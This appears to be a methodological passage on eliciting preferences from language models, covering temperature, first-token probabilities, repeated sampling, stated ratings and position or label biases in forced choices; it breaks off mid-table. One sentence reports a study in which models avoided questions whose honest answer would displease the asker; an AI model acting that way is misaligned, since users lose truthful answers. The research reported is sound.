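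Changing the temperature can also reverse the majority choice, which cannot happen with one-token answers. Suppose the first word of a model's reasoning determines whether it chooses portfolio A or B. At a temperature of 1, "growth", "returns" and "upside" each have a probability of 20% and lead to B, while "safety" has a probability of 40% and leads to A. The model therefore chooses B 60% of the time. At 0.5, softmax squares these probabilities before rescaling them to add up to one, and B's share falls to 43%. At 0, the model always begins with "safety" and chooses A. An evaluator who tested only at 0 would report a strict preference for A, even though the model usually chooses B at 1.

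Sun and Zhang tested answers of this kind at a range of temperatures. They told GPT-4o that it was in a shop to buy nappies and let it choose Pampers, Huggies or neither. For this test they priced Pampers at 31 cents and Huggies at 30, and collected 1,000 answers at each temperature. Below 1, the answers overstated the leading brand's share, and above 1 the shares became more even. Both changes are in the direction the simple rule predicts. They warn, however, that at temperatures other than 1 even the probabilities at the answer token may not average to their value at 1, because the temperature has already influenced the words before it.

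Their main experiment, at a temperature of 1, shows how much those earlier words mattered. It covered 16 prices for Pampers, again with 1,000 answers each. The model usually wrote a few stock words, such as "I would choose", before naming a brand. At a given price, the probability of Pampers at the answer token had an average variance of 0.0046 across runs, while the choices had a variance of 0.1109. The variance of the choices is the sum of the variance due to the preceding text and the variance due to the final draw, so the text accounts for about 4% and the final draw for the rest. Long reasoning could reverse those proportions, since a model that has already written its conclusion assigns nearly all the probability to the matching answer.

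Pooling answers from different prompts breaks the rule in a similar way, even when each answer is a single token. Suppose the riskier portfolio has an advantage of 0.4 on its merits, and whichever portfolio is listed second gets an advantage of 2 from its position. Averaged over both orders, the model picks the riskier one 54% of the time at a temperature of 1. At 0.1, position decides nearly every answer, and the average drops to 50%. Lowering the temperature hides the small preference instead of magnifying it, so an experimenter should run the temperature sweep separately for each order.

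### What published temperature checks found

Mazeika and colleagues usually asked each question ten times at a temperature of 1. To test whether these settings mattered, they varied the temperature and the number of answers for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, then refitted the statistical model that gives each outcome an average value. The fitted averages correlated above 0.99 across temperatures. The number of answers made more difference, at least for GPT-4o. This is unsurprising, because ten answers to one prompt have a standard error of about 16 percentage points when the split is nearly even.

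The correlation is good evidence that the overall ranking of outcomes doesn't depend on the temperature, but it is little evidence of what the ranking means. Changing the temperature multiplies all the logits by the same factor, which doesn't affect a correlation. Softmax alone would therefore produce high correlations for one-token answers, whether or not the logits expressed preferences. The outcomes also range from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. Differences that large dominate the correlation, so it can stay above 0.99 even when many closely ranked outcomes swap places.

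*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn et al., 2026) compares the effect of temperature with the effect of the task a model is doing. The researchers had models compare 15 countries in pairs on six traits, such as which has better "vibes" or a higher life expectancy. The models either had no stated task or were writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and they could reason for up to 768 tokens before answering. For each trait, the researchers tested whether two conditions produced different winners across the 105 pairs. They repeated the experiment on Llama-3.3-70B with reworded prompts and at six temperatures from 0 to 1.

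| What changed | Significant comparisons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 8 of 150 | 5% |
| Wording | 3 of 30 | 10% |
| Task | 22 of 60 | 37% |

At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce seven or eight significant results in 150, so the test detected no effect of temperature. But it was poorly suited to finding one, because it adds up shifts across pairs. A lower temperature raises the winning rate of some countries and lowers that of others, so the shifts tend to cancel. Trhlik and colleagues also dropped the answers that changed when they swapped the order of the countries, about a fifth of the total. Close pairs, where temperature matters most, probably lost the most answers. The comparison does show that the differences between tasks were not sampling noise.

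A change of temperature does not explain those differences either. In a second experiment, Trhlik and colleagues fitted scores to 50 outcomes separately for each task, fixing the score of "no change" at zero. A change of temperature would multiply all the scores by the same factor, leaving the ratio between any two unchanged. For a typical pair of outcomes, the largest ratio across the five conditions was 2.47 times the smallest. Some of that spread must be estimation error, because the highest of five noisy estimates will exceed the lowest even when the true ratio is the same in every condition.

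Huang and colleagues studied a different kind of variety, the spread of the probabilities a model writes in its answer. They gave models a list of 300 American airports and asked for a traveller's likely destinations over the next year, with a probability for each. They tested six combinations of departure airport and traveller at ten temperatures from 0.1 to 1, and collected ten answers for each combination at each temperature, for 600 calls in all. Higher temperatures spread the written probabilities more widely. The five most likely destinations held 57% of the total probability at a temperature of 0.1 and 49% at 1.

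Much of the variety remained with sampling turned off, at a temperature of 0. Across 20 answers for a traveller from Indianapolis, Llama-3.3-70B named 32 different destinations at a temperature of 0.2 and 27 at 0. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B named 100 at both settings. Huang and colleagues conclude that temperature amplifies the long tail of unlikely destinations but does not create it.

That conclusion fits their data, but it does not carry over to forced choices. The number a model writes beside an airport is part of its text, and the sampler never uses it to pick a destination. At a temperature of 0, the program picks the most likely token at each step, and the resulting text is a long list. Even at 0.2, a single answer from the larger model named 19 destinations. The list also describes a year of trips by an imagined traveller, who can fly to Chicago in March and Orlando in July without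 being undecided between them. The tail therefore gives no evidence that the model finds any two airports incomparable.

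## Choosing how to elicit the preference: token probabilities, repeated answers or stated judgments

An evaluator can learn how a model compares two portfolios by reading the probabilities it assigns to the answers "A" and "B", by counting its answers over many calls, by letting it reason before each answer, or by asking it to rate or price each portfolio. These methods measure different things, so they can give different results for the same model and pair.

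| Method | What it needs | What it measures | How it commonly fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | Access to probabilities, one call per prompt | The chance of each answer if the model answers at once | The model would normally begin with other words |
| Repeated short answers | Many calls | The same chance, with sampling error | Too few answers to tell a tie from a modest preference |
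| Repeated answers after reasoning | Many long calls | The chance of each answer, averaged over lines of reasoning | Different causes give the same split |
| Stated rating, price or strength | A few calls | A judgment the model writes down | The judgment doesn't match the model's choices |

### Reading the first token

To use token probabilities, an evaluator sends the question once and records the probability of each permitted letter as the first token of the reply. Suppose A has a probability of 0.36 and B 0.54, with the other 0.10 spread over the rest of the vocabulary. Dividing B's probability by the sum of the two gives B a share of 60%. This figure has no sampling error, so one call replaces hundreds of sampled answers.

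Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, argues that the ordering of a model's scores is better evidence of its preference than the sampled token. A model whose scores strongly favour a truthful answer will occasionally produce a false one, and counting that as a preference for lying would be a mistake. Likewise, the 40 answers for A in the portfolio case do not mean that the model preferred A 40 times.

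The method is unreliable when the model would not normally start its reply with a letter. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.01, B with probability 0.02 and "I" with probability 0.90. B has 67% of the probability given to the two letters, but that figure describes only the 3% of replies that open with A or B. The usual reply, which begins "I would choose", may favour A.

Hu and Levy (2023) advised researchers not to replace probability measurements with questions when a task translates easily into probabilities. In early chat models, however, the probabilities of the option letters could be a poor guide to the written answer. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the option letter most likely to come first with the choice in the full reply, using 414 survey questions on public issues and six chat models. The two disagreed 66% of the time for the smallest Llama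 2 model and 13% for the largest. Refusals caused many of the mismatches, but not all. When the prompt included a sample answer of "C", the largest Llama 2 model's most probable letter was C about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers were also more stable when the prompt changed, except in the one model whose written answers matched its first tokens.

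Even in newer models, a near-certain first token can reveal little about the final answer. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 4 31B gave its most likely first token a probability of 0.995 on school maths problems, and its twentieth most likely less than one in a million. Forcing the model to begin with one of the less likely tokens barely changed how often it reached the right answer.

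Two checks catch most of these failures. An evaluator can report the combined probability of the permitted letters, which Buchanan and Foster's completeness index measures, to show whether the model would give one of those letters as its answer. The evaluator can also sample a few dozen full replies and check whether they agree with the first-token probabilities.

### Scoring answers of several tokens

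When the answers are phrases, the probability of each one follows from the chain rule:

P(answer) = P(first token) × P(second token, given the first) × P(third token, given the first two) × …

Suppose a model can answer "bonds", one token with a probability of 0.30, or "global equity fund", three tokens with probabilities of 0.40, 0.80 and 0.90. Three ways of scoring these answers give three different results.

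| Scoring rule | "bonds" | "global equity fund" | Share for the equity fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token only | 0.30 | 0.40 | 57% |
| Whole answer | 0.30 | 0.288 | 49% |
| Geometric mean per token | 0.30 | 0.66 | 69% |

Only the whole-answer score gives the probability of an answer's exact words. But it penalises long answers, because each extra token multiplies the score by at most one. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025) lists this length bias among the method's weaknesses and notes that the choice of correction matters. Taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities removes the penalty, but the result is not the probability of any output.

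A model can also name the same option in different words, which add nothing to the score. For example, it may follow "global" with "stock fund". Even a single word can appear as any of several tokens, so *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) adds up the probabilities of "red" and "Red", each with and without a space in front. The paper calls this approach imperfect because a sentence can continue grammatically in many other ways.

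Labeling the options with single letters avoids most of these problems, but the evaluator then has to correct for any preference the model has for particular letters. If the options must appear as phrases, the evaluator can use the probabilities at the point where the phrases diverge, as long as each option starts with a different token.

### Counting repeated answers

When token probabilities are unavailable, researchers usually sample repeated answers instead. Chawla and colleagues label the options in each pair with two random letters, ask the question in several wordings with the options in both orders, and sample a fixed number of replies to each version. They discard replies that name neither label and count how often the model chooses each option. This works with any model, but it takes more calls than most studies make.

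If 5 of 10 answers favour B, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.24 to 0.76, using Wilson's method for small samples. The result is compatible with a tie, but also with a three-to-one preference in either direction. For an 80% chance of detecting that a true rate of 0.6 differs from 0.5, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of answers needed is

n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194

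The number rises steeply as the true rate approaches 0.5.

| True rate for B | Answers needed for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 47 |
| 0.60 | 194 |
| 0.55 | 783 |
| 0.51 | About 19,600 |

Failing to detect a difference doesn't establish a tie. To fit the whole 95% interval between 0.45 and 0.55, an evaluator needs about 380 answers, even if they split exactly in half. If the evaluator tests many pairs, some ties will also look like preferences by chance, about five among 105 exactly tied pairs at the 5% level.

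The number of calls grows with the number of pairs. Comparing 15 portfolios at 194 answers per pair takes 20,370 calls. The 500 outcomes in *Utility Engineering* form 124,750 pairs, which would take about 24 million calls at the same rate. Mazeika and colleagues instead collected about ten answers per question and fitted one model to all of them. Pooling the answers this way recovers much of the precision lost by asking each question fewer times, but only by assuming that every outcome has a place on one scale, which is in doubt when options might be incomparable.

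Asking for many answers in a single reply does not replace sampling each answer separately. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) describes a method in which the model writes 30 draws from its own distribution as one string of digits. Each digit depends on those before it, so later digits can be chosen to balance earlier ones, and the string carries less information than 30 separate answers.

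### Model belief

Sun and Zhang combine sampling with token probabilities. They let the model write its reply and find the pivot token, the first one that settles which option the model chooses. In "I would choose Pampers", this is the token that begins the brand name. They take the probabilities of all the options at that point, rescale them to add up to one, and call the result "model belief".

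They prove that average belief equals the model's true choice rate when the temperature is 1 and the sampler uses the full vocabulary. Given the words already written, the chance that the model chooses Pampers is the rescaled probability of Pampers at the pivot, and averaging over those words gives the overall rate. They also prove that belief varies less from run to run than the choices do, because it leaves out the randomness of the final draw. The two vary equally only when the probability at the pivot is always 0 or 1, since the final draw is then not random.

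Their nappy experiment with GPT-4o shows how many runs belief can save. Using 1,000 answers at each of 13 prices, they estimated that every extra cent on the price of Pampers lowered the log-odds of choosing it by 0.463. With only one run per price, the average estimate was 0.468 from belief and 8.754 from choices. A single choice at each price can make the model appear to switch abruptly from Pampers to Huggies, which makes the fitted curve far too steep. To be within 10% of the right figure 95% of the time, they needed 5 runs per price with belief and 93 with choices. To be within 5% as often, they needed 16 and 383.

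The proof concerns the choice rate, and an evaluator still has to show that the rate reflects a preference. The name "belief" doesn't mean that the model believes anything about the brands. The saving also depends on the short replies in this experiment. The pivot was about the sixth token on average, so very little had been decided before the final draw, and removing that draw removed nearly all the variance.

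### Splitting the variance when the model reasons

When a model reasons at length, an evaluator can ask whether its answers vary because the reasoning differs or because the reasoning leaves the matter open. Let p be the probability of B at the final answer, given the reasoning in one run. If r is the overall rate of choosing B, the variance of the choices splits into two parts:

r(1 − r) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

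The average of p(1 − p) is the variance within chains of reasoning, and the variance of p is the variance between them. Here are two models that both choose B half the time.

| Where the chains end | Within chains | Between chains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half at 0.98, half at 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| All at 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

In the top row, the model reaches a firm verdict in every chain, but the verdicts conflict. It might focus on growth in one run and choose the riskier portfolio, then focus on safety in another and reject it. A chooser facing incomparable options could behave this way, because it can find a sufficient case for either. So could a model whose answers follow a mixture of rankings, or one that considers the options tied, breaks the tie early and then defends its choice. Reading probabilities instead of choices would reduce the number of runs needed here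 by only about 8%.

In the bottom row, the answer is still open after the reasoning, and the final draw determines it every time. This looks more like a tie, but the options could also be incomparable, with no consideration that favours one of them overall. The reasoning may even have no effect on the model's answer. Neither pattern alone is enough to distinguish indifference from incomparability.

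The split also depends on where the evaluator measures p. A chain that ends with "so I choose B" will almost always lead to the answer B, even if the model was evenly balanced one sentence earlier. All the variance then appears between chains, although a single draw near the end produced it. To check for this, the evaluator can cut each chain at several points and ask for an immediate answer. If p moves from 0.5 to 0.98 when the model first mentions growth, growth probably drove the choice. If p moves only in the concluding sentence, the choice was close to random, and little evidence remains that conflicting arguments explain the variance.

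Without token probabilities, an evaluator can estimate p by sampling several final answers from the same chain. This exaggerates the variance between chains, because each estimate of p contains sampling error. With ten answers per chain and every true p equal to 0.5, the estimates will have a variance of about 0.025, although the true variance between chains is 0. The evaluator should therefore estimate the average sampling variance and subtract it from the variance of the estimates.

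Closed models often make this analysis impossible. Some interfaces return no probabilities, and others return them only for the few most likely tokens. Sun and Zhang point out that models such as OpenAI's o3 may hide their reasoning and return only the final answer. Providers also have a commercial reason to withhold detailed outputs, because competitors could use them to train imitations. An evaluator who sees only final answers gets a variance of 0.25 for both models in the table and cannot tell them apart.

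Even when a model's reasoning is visible, the point where it decides can be hard to find, because the model may name one option, weigh it and then choose the other. Asking for the decision before the explanation solves that problem but, as Sun and Zhang acknowledge, may miss important turning points in the reasoning.

### Asking for a rating, a price or a strength

Stated judgments need the fewest calls. An evaluator can have a model score each portfolio from 1 to 10, name a selling price for it, or say how strongly it prefers one to another. Rating 15 portfolios separately takes 15 calls, compared with 105 to ask about every pair.

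A single rating or price is poorly suited to detecting incomparability because it places every option on one scale, so the results will look like a complete ranking whatever the model's preferences are. Two portfolios that both score 7 may be tied or incomparable, or the scale may be too coarse to show a small difference.

Models can also write down probabilities. Huang and colleagues used this method because reading token probabilities and sampling repeated choices were both impractical at the scale of their study. Written probabilities are enough to test whether a model's distribution is reproducible, which was their question. But a model could write "60%" for an option every time and still choose it in 90% of forced choices.

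Research on survey simulation tends to favour asking the model to write out a distribution over the possible answers. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* uses this method because earlier work found that it outperformed token probabilities, which are concentrated on a few answers much more than human opinion is. This is a good reason if the aim is to imitate a population, but it matters less when studying the model's own choices, because the model may really choose the same answer nearly every time.

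A model's self-reported probabilities and token probabilities can be related without being interchangeable. *Empirical Characterization of Inference-Time Elicited Probability Transformations in Large Language Models* (2026) compared them on difficult science questions. For GPT-5.2, the same coefficient had a median of about 1.06 when fitted to self-reported probabilities and 0.80 when fitted to token probabilities. The comparison covered only 30 problems and concerned factual answers rather than preferences.

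It is safer to use a separate conversation to ask a model how strongly it prefers the option it chose. Shkolnikov describes a game in which a model is asked to pick a secret number from 1 to 10, reply "DONE" and later reveal the number. If the temperature is 0 until the final question and higher for the last reply, every game is identical up to that question, yet the revealed numbers can differ. The revealed number therefore doesn't show that the model had picked it earlier. Similarly, asking a model how strongly it preferred B just after it has answered B may produce a justification of that answer.

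Economists often work out a price from people's choices instead of asking for it directly. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) applies this method to language models. If a sea view raises the log-odds of choosing a hotel room by 0.6, and every extra £10 lowers them by 0.2, the view is worth £30. For one-token answers, changing the temperature rescales both effects equally, so the price stays at £30. In the paper, however, paraphrasing the questions made the estimated prices vary widely. Smaller models also often showed strong order effects, or made choices that the fitted statistical model explained poorly.

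### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported in 1971 that people often choose a gamble with a high chance of a small prize over one with a low chance of a large prize, yet put a higher price on the second. A preregistered experiment with 28 pairs of gambles found the same pattern in Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. In separate conversations, each model chose between the two gambles and named a selling price for each. The experimenter collected ten answers to every question, at each model's lowest and highest reasoning settings.

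Let c be the share of answers that choose the safer gamble, and v the chance that the safer gamble gets the higher price, with ties counting as half. The chance that a choice and a pair of prices disagree is

inconsistency = c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v

If a model chooses the safer gamble 70% of the time but prices it higher only 40% of the time, its inconsistency is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 54%. In the main version of the experiment, inconsistency averaged 48.4% at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at the highest.

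A model that answered both questions by tossing a coin would disagree with itself 50% of the time, so the 48.4% alone does not show a systematic reversal. But the disagreements mostly went in one direction. At the lowest settings, the models chose the safer gamble and priced the riskier one higher in 38.9% of cases, and did the opposite in only 9.5%. Coin tosses would make the two equally common. The gap of 29.4 percentage points fell to 20.1 at the highest settings, so extra reasoning removed about a third of the systematic reversal.

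The models were rarely inconsistent when one gamble was plainly better than the other, so they could compare gambles in general. A likely explanation for the reversal, borrowed from research on people, is that asking for a price draws attention to the size of the prize, while asking for a direct choice draws attention to the chance of winning. The experiment was not designed to test this explanation, and it can't show whether the gambles were incomparable. A model that doesn't rank the gambles could choose between them by the chance of winning and price them by the size of the prize, but a model with a complete ranking would produce the same reversal if its prices were biased towards large prizes.

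### Ratings, choices and behaviour

The reply format can change the results even when the question is a direct choice. In the twelve-task experiment, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered either in free text or in a fixed format that forced a selection. The task ratings had the same signs in both formats but often different sizes. In free text, both models frequently refused to choose between two tasks they disliked, so those ratings were much less certain.

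In a much larger comparison, *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) gave 35 model configurations the same 5,144 situations in several formats. The models rated each possible response by itself on a six-step scale, chose between pairs of responses in both orders, and wrote free answers. For one situation, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response offering support and financial advice. But a different response won all eight of its pairwise comparisons, and the model's free answer focused on legal options and safety.

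To measure how well ratings predicted choices, Chetvergov and colleagues scored each choice 1 if the model picked the response it had rated higher, 0 if it picked the lower-rated one and 0.5 if the ratings were tied. Random choices would average 0.5. All 17 configurations with usable data scored above 0.5, with a median of 0.73, and ten of them also passed the team's checks for statistical significance and for consistency across four sets of situations. The other 18 configurations did not produce usable data, which is not evidence that their preferences were inconsistent.

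Free answers matched ratings and choices less well than those two matched each other. The team ranked ten basic values, such as security and achievement, by how strongly each model expressed them in each format. The median correlation was 0.73 between ratings and choices, 0.50 between choices and free answers, and 0.43 between ratings and free answers. The two figures for free answers are exploratory because they depend on automated scoring of the text and no configuration had enough scorable answers to meet the team's own standard.

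The models also tended to choose their own free answers over the responses the researchers supplied, with a median preference of 0.79 on a scale from −1 to 1. A forced choice may therefore offer two options that the model would not have produced on its own.

These results do not show how much of the disagreement comes from pairs of responses that a model rates almost equally, where a mismatch between its rating and its choice is unsurprising. The models answered each question once, at temperature 0, so a logit gap of 0.02 counted as much as a gap of 4. Repeating the choices at temperature 1, or reading the token probabilities, would show whether mismatches also occur when the preference looks strong.

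Some evidence suggests that weak comparisons account for part of the disagreement. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared how 24 models ranked 16 values in the abstract with the values they favoured in 3,000 dilemmas. When the models had to pick a side every time, the correlation between the two varied greatly across models and was only about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B. It rose to about 0.7 when that model could answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions and the researchers dropped the comparisons where it did.

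Researchers disagree about which choices count as revealed preferences. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) contrasts a model's stated principles with its decisions in specific scenarios, such as whether to divert a trolley. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that those decisions are hypothetical too, because they have no consequences. In their experiments, 20 models named their preferred task on the first line of the reply and then had to do it. The models chose the shorter version of a task more often when the work was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. They also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking, a preference that a questionnaire could easily miss.

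Making the model do the task it chooses is better than asking for a hypothetical choice, but it makes less difference for a language model than for a person. If the model answers immediately, it computes the logits for its choice before doing any of the work, so the choice can differ from a hypothetical one only because the prompt indicates that the work will follow.

In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) observed behaviour over a longer period. They first asked Claude models what they would most like to discuss. The models then explored four virtual rooms containing letters on their favourite topics, coding problems, repetitive tasks or criticism. In some conditions, the researchers attached costs and rewards to the rooms. The models' stated preferences generally correlated with their behaviour, though more closely in some models and conditions than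 in others. The models made each decision with a record of their earlier actions in view, so reading ten letters in one room is much weaker evidence of a preference than choosing that room ten times independently.

Choices under uncertainty raise a further difficulty because they depend on both what the model thinks is likely and what it values. A model that recommends a biopsy may consider cancer probable, or it may consider a missed cancer much worse than an unnecessary procedure. Yamin, Tang and colleagues, in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, separate the two by collecting the model's stated probabilities and its decisions, then estimating the preferences over outcomes that would best explain the decisions. If the model reports its uncertainty inaccurately, the error carries over into the estimated preferences.

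## Removing position and label effects before calling a pair a tie

Every forced choice lists one option first and gives each option a label, so a model can answer without comparing the options. Suppose the first option is labeled "A" and a model always answers "A". If someone asks it about the two portfolios 100 times in each order, it picks the riskier one every time when that one is listed first and never when it is listed second. Its answers don't vary within either order, but the average over both is a 50–50 split, the same as for a model that answers at random.

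| Share choosing the riskier portfolio | Listed first | Listed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that always answers "A" | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Model that answers at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A report should give the results for each order separately, because averaging them hides the difference between a model that always answers "A" and one that chooses at random. Ten answers in each order are enough to tell these two models apart, since random choice would give 20 "A"s in a row only about once in a million tries. A weaker bias takes more answers to detect. If a model picks an option 60% of the time when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, an evaluator needs about 97 answers per order for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

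*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed 27 runs in which models chose between two texts, and found that the order of the texts decided the choice for 8% to 84% of items, depending on the run, with a median of 40%. In two runs of the same comparison on the same day, GPT-3.5 picked the first text 11% of the time in one and 49% in the other, so a position effect measured in one run may not hold in the next.

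Each pair has to be checked for position and label effects, because a model can have them and still look balanced overall. In *PerSo* (2026), 12 of 15 models chose the first option between 45% and 58% of the time, but a model could reach 50% by always answering "A" on half the pairs and "B" on the rest. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), using one fixed arrangement of the answers misstated the model's overall abstention rate by only 0.21 percentage points, yet changing the arrangement switched the model between answering and abstaining on 7.8% of the questions.

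### Subtracting the position effect

Averaging percentages over both orders keeps a position effect from favoring either option, but it also makes any real preference look weaker. In the earlier example, where the second slot added 2 to the log-odds, the riskier portfolio's advantage of 0.4 on its merits produced an average of 54% instead of 60%.

Buchanan and Foster avoid this by averaging log-odds instead. In the example, the log-odds of choosing the riskier portfolio are 2.4 when it comes second and −1.6 when it comes first:

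merit gap = (2.4 + (−1.6)) / 2 = 0.4

position effect = (2.4 − (−1.6)) / 2 = 2

The correction works if position adds the same amount in both orders. *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (2024) also treats position bias as a constant added to an option's score. When that constant is large enough, averaging choices over both orders gives chance-level results whichever option the model prefers.

Log-odds calculated from sampled answers can also hide a preference. If a model answers "A" 100 times out of 100 in both orders, the raw log-odds are infinite. A common fix is to add half an answer to each count, which gives an estimated merit gap of 0 with a 95% interval from roughly −2 to 2. That interval includes a preference strong enough to produce an 88–12 split if there were no position effect. Reading the logits directly avoids this problem.

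### Does "always A" express indifference?

Mazeika and colleagues argue that models have learned to express indifference in forced choices by always answering "A" or always answering "B". They found that this strategy became rarer in larger models but did not disappear. On a random sample of pairs where the models had no confident preference, GPT-4o often favoured "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B".

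Their main evidence is that, across many models, fitted utilities predicted held-out choices markedly better after averaging over both orders. But the same improvement would occur under other explanations. If a model always answers "A" and an evaluator uses only one order for each pair, the answers can put x above y, y above z and z above x, which no set of utilities fits. Averaging over both orders turns each result into an even split, which three equal utilities fit perfectly. This happens whether "A" expresses indifference, fills in for a missing ranking or is a habit, so the improvement is a good reason to average but doesn't show which explanation is right.

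They also give an example in which GPT-4o chose between a car and a sum of money.

| Sum offered | Answer with the money as A | Answer with the car as A | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | B | A | Car both times |
| $3,000 | A | A | Whichever came first |
| $10,000 | A | B | Money both times |

The example shows that a model can have an order effect on one pair and clear preferences on similar ones. Mazeika and colleagues are right that an order effect does not make a model's preferences meaningless, but their conclusion that GPT-4o is indifferent at $3,000 does not follow. If it were indifferent there and valued money, it should choose $3,100 over the car in both orders, whereas if it found the two incomparable, it might still answer "A" in both orders at $3,100 or even $4,000. Testing three amounts can't show which is true, because the range over which GPT-4o answers "A" both times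 could be a few dollars wide or nearly $9,000 wide.

Even a wide range could come from a complete ranking combined with a position effect. Suppose a model values the car at $3,000, each 10% increase in the money adds about 0.95 to the log-odds of choosing the money, and being in the first slot adds 5 to the log-odds of choosing an option. This model would reproduce all three rows of the table about 98% of the time. It would also favour "A" in both orders for every sum from about $1,820 to $4,950, although it is indifferent only at $3,000.

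A better test would use many sums of money and correct the log-odds for position. In this example, the corrected log-odds would rise steadily and cross zero only at $3,000. If they stayed near zero from $2,000 to $4,500, a precise cash value for the car would be hard to defend, and incomparability would be a serious possibility.

### Evidence that position can be a habit

Some models choose by position even when the options differ greatly. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) had 28 models choose between real New York hotels with one to five stars and prices from $45 to $1,650 a night. Each task appeared in both orders. At temperature 0, five models picked the first-listed hotel in 88% to 100% of cases: Llama 3.2 1B, Mistral 7B, Qwen3 0.6B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B.

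Kireyev treats always answering "A" as a failure to engage with the options and does not estimate preferences for these models. If the answer expressed indifference, the models would have to be indifferent between nearly all the hotels. The two 8B Llama models did respond weakly to price in the few cases where they did not choose the first option, so position may have outweighed a slight preference for cheaper rooms.

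A temperature of 0 can turn a tiny advantage into a fixed answer, so Kireyev repeated the two-hotel tasks at 0.7. Four of the five models still picked the first hotel 89% to 99% of the time. Qwen3 0.6B fell to 52%, but its choices barely depended on the hotels' attributes. The sampler also cut off the least likely tokens, so it would never pick the second hotel if the first had a probability of 95% or more. The results may therefore overstate how strongly the models preferred the first hotel, but a negligible advantage could not have produced rates of 89% or more. This is evidence that position bias exists, but all five models are small, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4o has the same bias.

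Identical options are a cleaner test because an option is always exactly as good as itself. Buchanan and Foster listed each of 170 portfolios against a copy of itself and computed a reflexivity index:

reflexivity = 1 − |P(A) − P(B)| / (P(A) + P(B))

An even split scores 1, a 60–40 split scores 0.8, and always giving the same letter scores 0.

| Model | Reflexivity | Model | Reflexivity |
|---|---|---|---|
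| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | GPT-4o | 0.009 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.797 | GPT-4o mini | 0.008 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.269 | Qwen 3 14B | 0.001 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.088 | Gemma 4 31B | 0.000 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.072 | Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.000 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.014 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.000 |

GPT-4o's score corresponds to giving the same letter about 99.5% of the time. This supports part of the account by Mazeika and colleagues, that most of these models give a nearly fixed answer to a known tie instead of choosing at random. But a habit of favoring one position would produce the same result, because two copies of a portfolio differ only in position.

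Buchanan and Foster also measured how often seven open models picked the same slot in both orders. The models never did so when one portfolio was better on both return and risk, but they did so 14% of the time when the portfolios traded return against risk and 42% of the time when the fitted utilities were equal. The 14% contradicts a statement in the paper's main text that models follow position only when the portfolios are identical. Pairs with equal fitted utilities were often not ties for the models, since the corrected log-odds for these pairs averaged 1.8 in absolute value.

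Position should decide more choices as the options get closer, whether "A" expresses indifference or a fixed habit. If it expresses indifference, the position effect should shrink as the preference gets stronger, whereas the effect of a habit should stay the same size and be outweighed by the preference. Buchanan and Foster sorted menus into thirds by how hard they expected the choice to be. For Llama 3.1 70B, position added about 0.56 to the log-odds on average, and the thirds differed by only 0.07, which looks like a habit. For Gemma 2 9B, the average was 0.79 and the thirds differed by 0.90, so a fixed habit doesn't describe that model. The size of that difference alone doesn't show that the effect was largest near ties.

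Llama 3.1 8B's choices are further evidence of habit. It split its answers between identical portfolios about 58–42, the most even split among the twelve models. An advantage that small would lead it to pick the first hotel about 62% of the time at a temperature of 0.7, but in Kireyev's test it did so 89% of the time. Position therefore affected its choices more when the hotels differed than when the portfolios were identical, which is the opposite of what we would expect if it picked by position to express indifference. The difference in the prompts' length and format may explain the change, so an evaluator can't assume that a position effect measured on one prompt applies to another.

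Asking a model to reason before it chooses doesn't reliably reduce position effects. When Buchanan and Foster tried this on four models, the position effect in Llama 3.1 8B grew from 0.17 to 2.63, and in Qwen 3 8B it changed from 0.30 in favour of the first option to 1.14 in favour of the second.

### Position or label?

In the usual format, the first option is always labelled A, so reversing the order changes both an option's position and its label. Earlier studies disagree about which one causes the bias. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* reports that Zheng and colleagues traced it to the label tokens, while Pezeshkpour and Hruschka attributed it to position when a model is unsure between its top choices. *GYROval* (2026) describes the question as still contested.

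Position alone affects choices in at least some models. *When the Judge Acts* (2026) had a model choose between images labelled with letters, then replaced the letters with arbitrary two-character codes. The model still picked the first image 52% of the time, compared with 28% expected from uniform choice. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) reversed the numbering of long lists, and models still favoured the early positions.

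An evaluator can separate the two effects by asking each question in four versions. Suppose x and y are exactly tied, the first slot adds 1 to an option's log-odds, and the label A adds 2. The log-odds of choosing x are then:

| | x labelled A | x labelled B |
|---|---|---|
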